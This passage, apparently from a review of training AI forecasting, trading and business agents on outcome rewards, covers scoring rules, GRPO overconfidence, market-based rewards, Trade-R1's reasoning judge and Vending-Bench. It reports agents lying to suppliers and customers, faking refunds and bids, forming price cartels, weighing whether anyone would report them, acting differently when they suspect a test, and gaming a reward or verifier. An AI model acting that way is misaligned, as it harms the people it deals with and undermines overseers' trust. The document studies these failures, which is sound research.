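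*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used no market. Its software took news published up to a certain date and wrote questions about what would happen next. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news and recorded the results. The researchers discarded questions that this "resolver" could not settle with confidence. The resolver had no access to the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise to the reward, but the forecaster could not influence its decisions.

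They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions with the logarithmic score. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239, and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211. The untrained model was a very weak baseline, since a program that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

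*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that allows a stricter comparison. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others, of which 28.5% settled as yes. Always answering 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.186, and training with the Brier score lowered that to 0.165, so the model learned more than the base rate.

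The experiment mainly compared five proper scoring rules, which differ in how steeply they penalize errors across the scale. Training with the logarithmic score gave almost the same Brier score (0.165) and the lowest calibration error (0.043). A rule that concentrates its penalties near 50% did worst, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095. It also produced answers about seven times as long as those from the rule with the shortest answers. The full comparison used one training run per rule, so the order of the top few could easily change. A developer can conclude that a proper score is necessary but doesn't by itself determine how well the training will go.

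All these models were given their evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find its own. The agent searches a news archive cut off at the forecast date, reads articles, runs calculations and gives a probability for each possible outcome. It returns to the same question on several dates, and every forecast is scored against the final result, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training tasks. Forecasts on one event share a result, so they don't count as independent evidence in the noise calculation, but they show the agent how the same question looked with more and less information.

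The underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test set and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores sum the squared errors over all the possible outcomes of a question, so lower is better and the maximum is 2. Assigning equal probability to every outcome would have scored 0.771 and 0.680. Ye and colleagues split the remaining loss into an information gap (the agent failed to find evidence that was available) and a reporting gap (it misjudged the evidence it had). They had the trained and untrained agents forecast from each other's evidence and found that training had narrowed both gaps. Training on outcomes can therefore improve how an agent searches, even though the outcome doesn't show which searches helped.

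### GRPO and overconfidence

In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the model trained with ordinary GRPO placed 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

Bereket and Leskovec's explanation, that the division discards the size of a mistake, also explains why the problem reinforces itself. Suppose a group has two forecasts, 55% and 65%, under the logarithmic score. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.17 better; if not, it scores 0.25 worse. The penalty is 1.5 times the gain. With forecasts of 80% and 90%, the penalty is about 6 times the gain, and with 95% and 99% it is 39 times. These growing penalties should keep a forecaster from becoming too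 extreme. The division makes gain and penalty count equally in every case, so it removes more of this protection as the forecasts become more extreme.

In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, a small model had to learn the true rates of 20 categories of event. Ordinary GRPO trained the model to predict 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above. The model still predicted the result correctly 75% of the time, as often as with the other methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the fault. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation of rewards and 0.036 without it.

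With more than two outcomes the distortion can take other forms. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, GRPO steers the forecast for outcome k towards a target proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

where q(k) is the true chance and σ(k) is how much the group's scores vary when k happens. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the scores vary twice as much when the first one wins. The weights are then 25, 30 and 20, and the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%. The forecast has flattened, and the favorite has changed. In their own experiments the division worsened the Brier score but had little effect on how often the agent's top choice was right.

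The fix is to subtract the group's average and make no other adjustment. For a group of G answers, the expected advantage is then (G − 1)/G times the true one, so training pushes in the right direction, but slightly less strongly. PPO, an older algorithm that relies on a second model, and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, also avoid the fault.

Removing the division lets a few large errors dominate a training step. The Brier score limits this because no single loss exceeds 1. Turtel and colleagues still saw their modified GRPO model drift into a mixture of English, Chinese and gibberish, which the Brier score doesn't penalize as long as a valid number follows. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, random characters and missing explanations, and the problem became less frequent but did not disappear.

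### Profit as a measure of forecasting

Outcomes can settle both forecasts and trades, but the profit from a trade depends on its size and timing as well as on the forecast behind it. Suppose two agents both put the chance of an event at 60% when the contract price is 50 cents, and one stakes $10 while the other stakes $1,000. If the event fails to happen, the second agent loses a hundred times as much as the first, even though their forecasts were identical. An agent can also profit from a contract that ends up worthless by selling it early, after the price rises.

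*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much such choices matter by replaying one archive of Polymarket forecasts under different trading rules. Staking $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Making stakes proportional to the apparent mispricing lost 55.5%, because the largest bets went to the forecasts that were most confidently wrong. The paper's own system gained 15.9%. It rejected trades with stale data, low confidence or too few other traders, and staked a quarter of the Kelly bet on the rest. The Kelly bet, which is meant to maximize long-run growth, is (p − q)/(1 − q) of the agent's money for a forecast p and a price q. With a 60% forecast and a price of 50 cents, the full bet is 20% and a quarter of it is 5%.

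The forecasts behind all three results had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A developer who saw only the 15.9% gain would have concluded that the forecaster was good. The gain may also be luck, since it comes from 42 trades, some of them still open.

Training can also make a model more accurate but less profitable. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B daily Bitcoin prices, trading volume and technical indicators, and rewarded it for classifying the next day as bullish, bearish or in between. The trained model was significantly more accurate than the untrained version but earned less in simulated trading. Wang and colleagues report that the most accurate agent in that experiment returned −14.8%.

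Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which was the same for every correct label. An agent that gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 12% on one day is right 90% of the time but loses about 3% overall. Real events determined the reward, so *The Losing Winner* is also a warning to supporters of outcome rewards. An outcome reward trains the agent to do what the reward measures, and this one measured whether the agent predicted the direction of the price, which was the wrong target for training a trader.

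For someone who wants a forecaster, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, propose a contest without trading. In each round, agents give probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions. Each agent first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the numbers only after the deadline, so it cannot copy its rivals or change its mind. The contest then computes the Brier score and a margin over the market:

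margin = (market price − result)² − (forecast − result)²

If the price is 60 cents, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the margin is 0.12. An agent that repeats the market price always gets zero. The agent places no bets, so bet size and timing have no effect.

Even this cleaner measure requires many settled forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting a true average margin of 0.02 takes about 350 of them, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400, assuming the agent typically differs from the price by 15 points. An agent that differed by that much and gave the correct probability each time would have an expected margin of 0.15² = 0.0225, so 0.02 is close to the best it could achieve. Most real advantages will be smaller and take longer to confirm.

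The leaderboard in *Foresight Arena* is simulated and uses the names of real models as placeholders, so it is not evidence about those models. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that they have entered five kinds of agent in the live contest and are still collecting results.

The margin helps rank agents, but it adds nothing to GRPO training. The market's error on a question is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A developer who trains on outcomes needs the market price only to check afterwards whether the agent knows anything that traders don't.

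### Tasks that never settle

Many useful tasks have no observable outcome, or one that comes too late for training. Nobody can observe what unemployment would have been without a certain tax cut, and a question about the year 2100 won't settle for decades. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, suggest scoring forecasters against the prediction of a later, better-informed forecaster.

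Participants report one at a time, and each can see all earlier forecasts. After every report the market closes with a fixed probability, so with a 5% chance it lasts 20 reports on average. The final forecast r then stands in for the truth. A participant who moved the forecast from p to x earns the improvement in the expected logarithmic score:

r · log(x/p) + (1 − r) · log((1 − x)/(1 − p))

Someone who moved the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 if the last participant says 80%, and loses 0.09 if that participant says 50%. The last few participants receive a flat fee, because otherwise someone near the end could gain by misleading the last participant, whose answer sets the score. A false report from an earlier participant would hardly affect the final forecast, because enough new information arrives afterwards.

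Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, care only about their expected payment, and start from the same prior beliefs. Their information must also be independent given the true answer. Copies of one language model would probably violate this last condition, because they share training data and make the same mistakes. If all of them overrate a policy, the final forecast will be too favorable, and the market will reward them for agreeing.

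*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a critical review, objects to the name because participants report in turn and don't really trade. It is even more doubtful about ordinary markets that settle on their own closing price, which it likens to a bubble with no underlying value. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and paid out on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the review points out that this doesn't support self-settlement, because the traders had expected real results to decide their bets.

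A self-resolving market in effect still pays on prices, with a later price as the target. It can correct errors that later participants notice, but not those that everyone shares. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) try to base the result on something people can inspect. Their market pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts, and the evidence can settle the question if no event will.

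The design uses the logarithmic market scoring rule but lowers the depth b as good evidence accumulates. A trader who submits evidence and leaves the forecast unchanged expects to earn the drop in b multiplied by the market's uncertainty, which for a yes-or-no question at price p is −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p). Evidence therefore pays most when the answer is least clear. If it lowers b from 100 to 90, the trader expects to earn about $6.90 when the price is 50% but only $2 when the price is 95%. The sponsor's maximum loss is the same as in a market that keeps its opening depth. However, the market becomes thinner as good evidence accumulates. At b = 50, half the opening depth, moving the price from 50% to 90% costs $80 instead of $161.

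Hossain and colleagues' main example is a market on which AI model is better at a task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports every model that answers correctly. Once the market has collected a set number of items, K, it computes the share that supports each model and draws the winner at random, with better odds for higher shares. The randomness keeps traders from gaining much by holding back inconvenient evidence, because a trader with M items can shift the settlement probabilities by at most M/(τK) in total, where τ controls how random the draw is.

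Strengthening this protection makes the draw more random. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. With τ = 0.1, A wins the draw 88% of the time, but the guarantee gives almost no protection against a trader who holds 10 items, because it permits a total shift of 1. With τ = 1, the permitted shift falls to 0.1, but A wins only 55% of the time, so the bets pay out on something close to a coin toss. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organizer can ignore the draw and read the shares directly. That is useful to the organizer, but an agent trained on its earnings would still be learning from the draw.

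Someone also has to reject test questions that are wrong, irrelevant or repeated. Other traders can't do this fairly because they may have money on the result, so the proposal gives the job to a language model. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can bid for the right to challenge it by putting up a stake. The winning bidder writes a counterargument, and the same model reviews the verdict. If the model reverses it, the bidder recovers the stake and receives a small reward. Otherwise, the bidder loses the stake.

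The proofs assume that this judge measures the quality of evidence correctly, that traders may withhold evidence but not fabricate it, and that evidence costs nothing to gather. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge remains a central point of failure but expect better models to make fewer mistakes. Training an agent on its earnings in such a market would reward it for getting better at finding the mistakes that remain.

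## The case for checking how the profit was made

An outcome reward is based only on the result, such as a forecaster's final answer or a trader's or shopkeeper's profit, and not on how the agent reached it. Some researchers think this reinforces bad behavior even when the profit is real and correctly counted. An agent can make money by naming stocks that were rising anyway and inventing a reason, or by lying to a supplier, and training on the profit makes the agent more likely to invent reasons or lie again. These researchers propose a process check, which scores the agent's evidence and reasoning as well as the result.

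### Scoring the reasoning behind a trade

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a process check for stock picking. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to read a day's financial news and choose stocks from the mainland Chinese market. The market reward r was the return on the chosen stocks over the next ten days, minus trading costs and the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies.

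Sun and colleagues treat each return as a signal plus noise:

r = r* + ξ

Here r* is the return the reasoning deserves, and ξ is luck, which averages zero. Suppose one pick deserves 1% and another deserves nothing, and luck independently shifts each return with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The better pick then earns more only 56% of the time.

That kind of noise averages out over enough trades, but a persistent trend does not. If a few stocks climb for most of the training period, an answer that names them earns a reward regardless of the day's news. The model can learn to pick those stocks and then write a plausible justification. Sun and colleagues call such a model a momentum machine, because it bets that past winners will keep winning.

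To catch this, a second language model acts as judge and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Factuality:** how well the evidence in the news supports the reasoning.
- **Deduction:** how well the decision follows from the reasoning.
- **Consistency:** how well the evidence supports the decision.

The reasoning score s is the simple average of the three scores, so a false story can still score fairly well. If the news doesn't support the reasoning at all (0), but the decision follows from the reasoning (1) and happens to fit the news (1), s is 0.67.

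A program shortens the input before the judge reads it. It finds the passages that mention each chosen stock and keeps those most similar to the model's answer, which cuts the text from about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 10,000. When the judge had to read everything, the trained model's reasoning score was 0.807 instead of 0.974, and its return was 26% instead of 38%. But because the program favors passages that resemble the answer, the judge may never see bad news that the answer left out.

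Sun and colleagues tried two ways of combining s with the return. The fixed reward is r + 2s. The gated reward is r(0.5 + s) for a gain and r(2 − s) for a loss. They also tested plain multiplication, r × s. For a gain or loss of 4%, with r in percentage points, the rewards are:

| Return | Reasoning score | r × s | Fixed | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| +4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
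| −4 | 0.9 | −3.6 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| −4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −3.6 | −7.2 |

Under the fixed reward, raising s by 0.1 always adds 0.2. That bonus is small beside a return recorded as 4 percentage points but very large beside the same return recorded as 0.04, so the developer has to match the coefficient to the units. The gated reward avoids this problem because GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards. Under the gated reward, reasoning matters in proportion to the size of the gain or loss, so it hardly matters on a trade that breaks even.

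The gate reduces the reward for luck but doesn't remove it. A 10% gain with worthless reasoning still earns a reward of 5, while a 3% gain with perfect reasoning earns 4.5. A loss always earns a negative reward, however good the reasoning behind the trade was.

### Returns in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues trained on Chinese news from July 2024 to June 2025 and tested the models on the following four months. They then gave the same models American news and stocks from those four months, without further training. The table shows averages over five runs with different random seeds, with the standard deviation between runs after each return:

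| | China: return | China: Sharpe ratio | China: reasoning score | US: return | US: Sharpe ratio | US: reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.91% | 3.313 | | 10.43% | 2.415 | |
| Untrained model | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 2.791 | 0.897 | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 2.181 | 0.774 |
| Trained on return only | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 3.028 | 0.437 | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 1.712 | 0.659 |
| Fixed reward | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 3.065 | 0.956 | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 1.473 | 0.758 |
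| Gated reward | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 3.036 | 0.974 | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 1.951 | 0.777 |

The Chinese results support the diagnosis. Training on returns alone raised the return by 5 points, but it also halved the reasoning score and raised the hallucination rate (how often the model made things up) from 0.019 to 0.225. A developer who looked only at the profit would have seen an improvement. With the gated reward, the model earned almost exactly the same return and its hallucination rate fell to 0.001.

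That last improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the training directly rewarded a high reasoning score. The equal returns also show that the check did not make the model a better investor in China. There, the check helped by producing an explanation that a person could use to audit the trade. A user who knows the real reason for a purchase can tell when it no longer holds, which is impossible if the reason was invented.

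Sun and colleagues also argue that the gated reward produces reasoning that carries over to another market, since the model trained with it earned 15.34% in the US and the model trained on returns alone earned 12.63%. With five runs each, that 2.7-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The untrained model earned 16.90%, more than any trained version. Its US reasoning score was practically the same as the gated model's, and its hallucination rate was slightly lower. At most, the US test suggests that the gate limited the damage done by training in China.

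Every trained model earned more than the index in both countries but had a lower Sharpe ratio, which means it took more risk for each point of return than someone who bought the index. Four months is also a short record from which to infer skill, and the tests in both countries covered the same months.

### What the judge's score measures

Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the gate to help. If a trade makes money purely by luck, the reasoning behind it should be poor, so s should be close to 0 and the gate multiplies the reward by 0.5. Variance scales with the square of the multiplier, so the variance from luck falls to a quarter. When the reasoning is good, the multiplier rises to 1.5, which strengthens the training signal.

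This works only if lucky trades receive low scores. The judge can check whether a purchase fits the news, but not whether the news caused the stock to rise. A carefully argued trade can also succeed by luck, and the 1.5 multiplier then multiplies the variance by 2.25. The gated model's average score in the Chinese test was 0.974. With scores that high on nearly every trade, the gate would amplify lucky gains along with the others.

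High scores also bias the gated reward toward gambling, because the gate multiplies gains by more than losses whenever s is above 0.75. At s = 0.974, the multipliers are about 1.47 for gains and 1.03 for losses, so a bet with equal chances of gaining and losing 10% has an expected return of zero but an expected reward of +2.2 points before GRPO rescales it. In China, the gated model's largest fall from a peak was 12.0%, compared with 10.9% for the model trained on returns alone, which is consistent with this bias. However, the model with the fixed reward fell by nearly as much as the gated model, and its formula has no such bias.

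If the reasoning score tracked sound investment, models that score well should also earn more. In *Trade-R1*'s US test, DeepSeek-R1 earned the highest return (21.30%) despite having the lowest reasoning score (0.471) and a hallucination rate of 0.371. It received the same American news but none of this training. One model over four months can't disprove the link, but no comparison in *Trade-R1* establishes it either.

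The experiment with plain multiplication shows how a check on reasoning can end up encouraging bad reasoning. As the first table shows, a losing trade with a reasoning score of 0.9 brings a penalty of 3.6, while the same trade with a score of 0.2 brings a penalty of only 0.8. The model can therefore reduce its penalty on a losing trade by reasoning badly. Its reasoning score averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones, and it hallucinated more on the losing trades. The gated model averaged 0.975 on profitable trades and 0.966 on losing ones.

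Sun and colleagues conclude that the model learned to evade the penalty. The model had to write its reasoning before the result was known, so it could evade the penalty only where the news hinted at a loss. Poor reasoning might also have caused some of the losses, which would produce the same gap without any evasion. Either way, the formula rewards bad reasoning on losing trades, and the gate corrects this by penalizing that reasoning instead.

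Even with the gate, a model can learn what the judge tends to approve. Sun and colleagues ended training at a preset step to save computing power, and they leave open whether a model trained for longer would learn to get around the check, which they call "verifier hacking". DeepSeek had limited its own use of judge models because of the same risk.

### Businesses scored by their bank balance

An agent that runs a business has more ways to profit at others' expense than one that reads the news and trades stocks, because it also writes to suppliers, customers and rivals. *Vending-Bench 2*, made by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents as managers, simulates such a business. The agent receives $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make money. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers refund requests. Andon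 Labs tells the agent in its instructions that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Both versions rank finished models and don't train them, but they show which behavior a developer would reinforce by using the balance as a reward.

Dishonesty appeared early in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which set a record of $8,017.59. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how, in the arena, it organized a price cartel that raised bottled water to $3. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and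 later denied it.

Claude Opus 5 raised the record to $11,182 in July, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids in the process. In an arena game from the same series, described by Inc. Russia, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for bottled drinks that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the cut. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. Over the series, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with competitors and Sol broke two.

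By September the pattern had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

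| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games, invented supplier bids |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
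| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices |

The best score in the table came from a model that never lied, so the table doesn't support the idea that an agent must cheat to do well. But the table compares models of very different ability. GRPO compares attempts by the same model, and there a successful lie can decide which attempt scores higher. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the supplier matched it. That saved 35 cents per can. All else equal, training on the balance would favor that attempt over an honest one.

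It is also hard to establish the reverse, that honesty lowers profit. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 showed much less misconduct than its predecessors and earned much less. Most of the reported causes were incompetence. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine nearly empty. It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained. Honesty may explain part of that price difference, because Opus 4.7 had used deceptive tactics.

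Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Before agreeing to one deal, it considered whether anyone would report it, noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behavior, and decided that the rules did not forbid coordination. It then raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Andon Labs thinks that when the model declined to misbehave, it acted more from fear of consequences than on ethical grounds. If so, it could misbehave wherever it expects no penalty.

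Claude Fable 5 went further in excusing its conduct. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it calling price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then later in the same run planning a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a difference at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. Despite its misconduct, Fable 5 made less money than Opus 4.7.

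### Simulated customers and real money

These models often knew that nobody would be hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". People lie in games without lying at work, and a model might make the same distinction. Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson partly accepts this objection but doesn't think it invalidates the results, because nobody has shown that current models reliably tell a game from real life.

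Suspicion can also distort the profit figure. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 suspected all year that it was being tested. It recalled details from the benchmark's own paper, such as each product's set price sensitivity. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished 12th. Its balance therefore reflected its beliefs about the test as well as its business ability.

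Andon Labs also runs vending machines in the real world, and argues in its *Safety Report August 2025* that building safe AI requires evidence from real use. Its newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, which restricts misconduct directly instead of relying on the score to discourage it.

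In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, though it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost about $256.

This score is misleading even if nobody lied. An agent that did nothing would have broken even and beaten all three. New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, and a 77-hour profit figure includes the spending but leaves out most of the later income. Training on that figure would teach an agent to avoid spending.

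A check like the one in *Trade-R1* would not catch most of the misconduct in these tests. It tests whether the reasoning fits the evidence and whether the decision follows from the reasoning. Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, reduced each by about a fifth, and presented the results in an email as its previous distributor's prices. Its reasoning set out the calculation and the email followed from it, so a judge of coherence could give that plan a high score. To discourage such deception, a developer needs a judge that examines what the agent told other people, or a reward that includes what happens to them.

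### Adding other people's interests to the reward

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) took the latter approach in two simulated markets. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with REINFORCE++, another algorithm for learning from scores.

In one market, five firms sell the same product to 50 consumers, who buy from the cheapest firm they can see. Each unit costs a firm $1, and overhead costs $2 a day. Untrained models often undercut each other until they sold at a loss. When every firm ran on Gemini 3 Flash, 87% went bankrupt, and the survivors charged about 3.4 times the unit cost. The bankruptcy rate was 67% with GPT 5.4 and zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

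This is the opposite of the cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, probably because these firms could see each other's prices but couldn't exchange messages. But collusion doesn't require messages. Karten and colleagues note that simpler learning algorithms have kept prices high without them.

The firm they trained was a "stabilizing firm". Its prompt already told it to keep a steady price above cost whatever its competitors did, so training strengthened a policy that the designers had chosen. Nor was its reward simply profit. Karten and colleagues say they scored training episodes with their Economic Alignment Score, which averages four parts:

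¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p]

Here b is the bankruptcy rate, v is price volatility, d is the share of fraudulent sellers detected, f is the share of deceptive purchases, m is the market's survival rate, and p is the agent's profit, all scaled from 0 to 1. Profit makes up a quarter of the total.

Training raised the first part, stability, from 0.39 to 0.64 when all five firms had the stabilizing prompt, and to 0.62 when the mix varied. The survival rate of firms without the prompt also rose, from 0% to 68%. The price settled near $2. If five firms share 30 sales a day, overhead adds about 33 cents to each unit's cost, so a $2 price leaves a comfortable margin before the simulation's tax on cash.

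It is harder to tell whether customers benefited, because none of the score's four parts measures what they pay. Suppose the five firms agreed to charge $4 forever and customers kept buying. Bankruptcies and volatility would be zero, and survival and profit would be high. The score would reward the kind of agreement that Andon Labs counts as misconduct in its arena. A steady price can save a market from a ruinous price war, but the reward can't distinguish that from a cartel without a term for what customers pay.

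The other market deals with honesty. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest seller runs several accounts that advertise poor cars as good ones. When an account's approval rating falls below 30%, the seller replaces it with a new one. Karten and colleagues trained one of the buyers, with this reward:

0.4 × detection rate + 0.3 × surplus + 0.3 × market health

The buyer's surplus is the car's true value minus its price, scaled to match the other terms. It counted for 30% of the reward, and catching fraud counted for more. The buyer's fraud detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even as the number of fraudulent accounts grew from three to about seven. The buyer still bought from fraudulent accounts at a rate of 11%.

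The training made a buyer better at recognizing dishonesty but did not make any seller more honest. The reward also relies on information that a real marketplace would lack. The simulator records which accounts are fraudulent and how good every car is, so the developer can calculate the detection rate exactly. On a real site, the developer would have to estimate this information from complaints, reviews or a judge model, and the agent could then learn to exploit the estimate.

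Karten and colleagues found a smaller loophole in their own training formula. To keep the model close to its original version, they added a penalty based on the logarithm of the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. This logarithm should be positive on average, but it is negative whenever the new model gives a token a lower probability than the old one did. In those cases, the penalty rewarded the model for moving away from the original, and the model's behavior collapsed. Squaring the logarithm kept the penalty from going negative and fixed the problem.

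The model's overall score rose from 0.47 before training to 0.79 after, the highest of 20 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. The other models had not been trained on the score used to rank them. During training, the model's opponents were frozen copies of the original Qwen, and Karten and colleagues have not tested the trained model in markets where the other agents keep learning.

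## Does a good score in one market period predict the next?

An agent can trade honestly, give sound reasons for every trade, and still profit only because market conditions suited its habits. *Trade-R1*'s four-month test was too short to rule this out. If conditions change after training, the habits the agent learned will lose money.

### How a regime affects the reward

A regime is a stretch of time in which a market's statistical behavior stays roughly the same. Saqur (2024), in *What Teaches Robots to Walk, Teaches Them to Trade too*, gives the standard model, which goes back to the economist James Hamilton. A day's return o depends on the previous day's return and on a hidden state s:

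oₜ = μ(s) + φ(s) · oₜ₋₁ + σ(s) · εₜ

Here μ sets the average return, φ is the share of yesterday's move that carries over to today, and σ is the size of the random shocks ε. All three can change when the state changes, and traders see only the returns.

Suppose φ is +0.1 in one regime and −0.1 in the next. Leaving μ aside, a 2% rise one day is followed on average by a 0.2% rise the next day in the first regime and a 0.2% fall in the second. An agent that buys whatever rose yesterday makes money in the first regime and loses money in the second, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Training during the first regime would strengthen that behavior, and the developer couldn't tell from the profit figures that the profit depends on φ.

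An agent can also score well in one period because it took more market risk, then do badly when the market falls. An asset's beta is the percentage by which it typically moves when the whole market moves 1%. Suppose agent A has no skill and holds shares with a beta of 1.5, while agent B holds shares with a beta of 0.5 and picks them well enough to add 5 percentage points a year. If the market rises 20% in the first year, A earns 30% and B earns 15%. If it falls 20% in the second, A loses 30% and B loses 5%. Over the two years, A loses 9% and B gains about 9%, but a developer who trained or selected on the first year's profit would have favored A.

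The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a result that market exposure alone could explain. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, gave a Claude-based agent $100,000 of simulated money. It kept choosing large, steady companies, so Nesler pushed it toward riskier trades. It then gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%. A portfolio with a beta of 1.6 would have done as well without any skill. The agent's losses reached 22% at one point, and Nesler said that anyone could make money on options by "dumb luck".

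### How long a record has to be

The usual test of whether a record could be luck is its t-statistic: the average return above the safe rate, divided by the standard error of that average. Researchers commonly ask for at least 2. If returns are independent, then

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √years

An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. *Trade-R1*'s models had ratios of about 3 over four months in China, which gives a t-statistic of only 3 × √(1/3) ≈ 1.7.

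Over a given stretch of time, trading more often provides better evidence only if it raises the yearly Sharpe ratio. In the first season of Nof1's Alpha Arena, each model decided whether to buy, sell or hold every three minutes, according to magnusross's *Zero alpha*. That makes about 8,000 decisions over 17 days, but the record is still 17 days long. The strength of the evidence depends on the Sharpe ratio per period multiplied by the square root of the number of periods. Dividing a year into n periods makes the first smaller by a factor of √n and the second larger by the same factor, so their product doesn't change.

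Comparing two agents takes even longer. Distinguishing a Sharpe ratio of 1 from one of 0.5 at the same standard takes about 32 years if the agents' returns are uncorrelated. If their correlation is 0.8, because both agents trade the same stocks on the same days, it takes about six and a half years.

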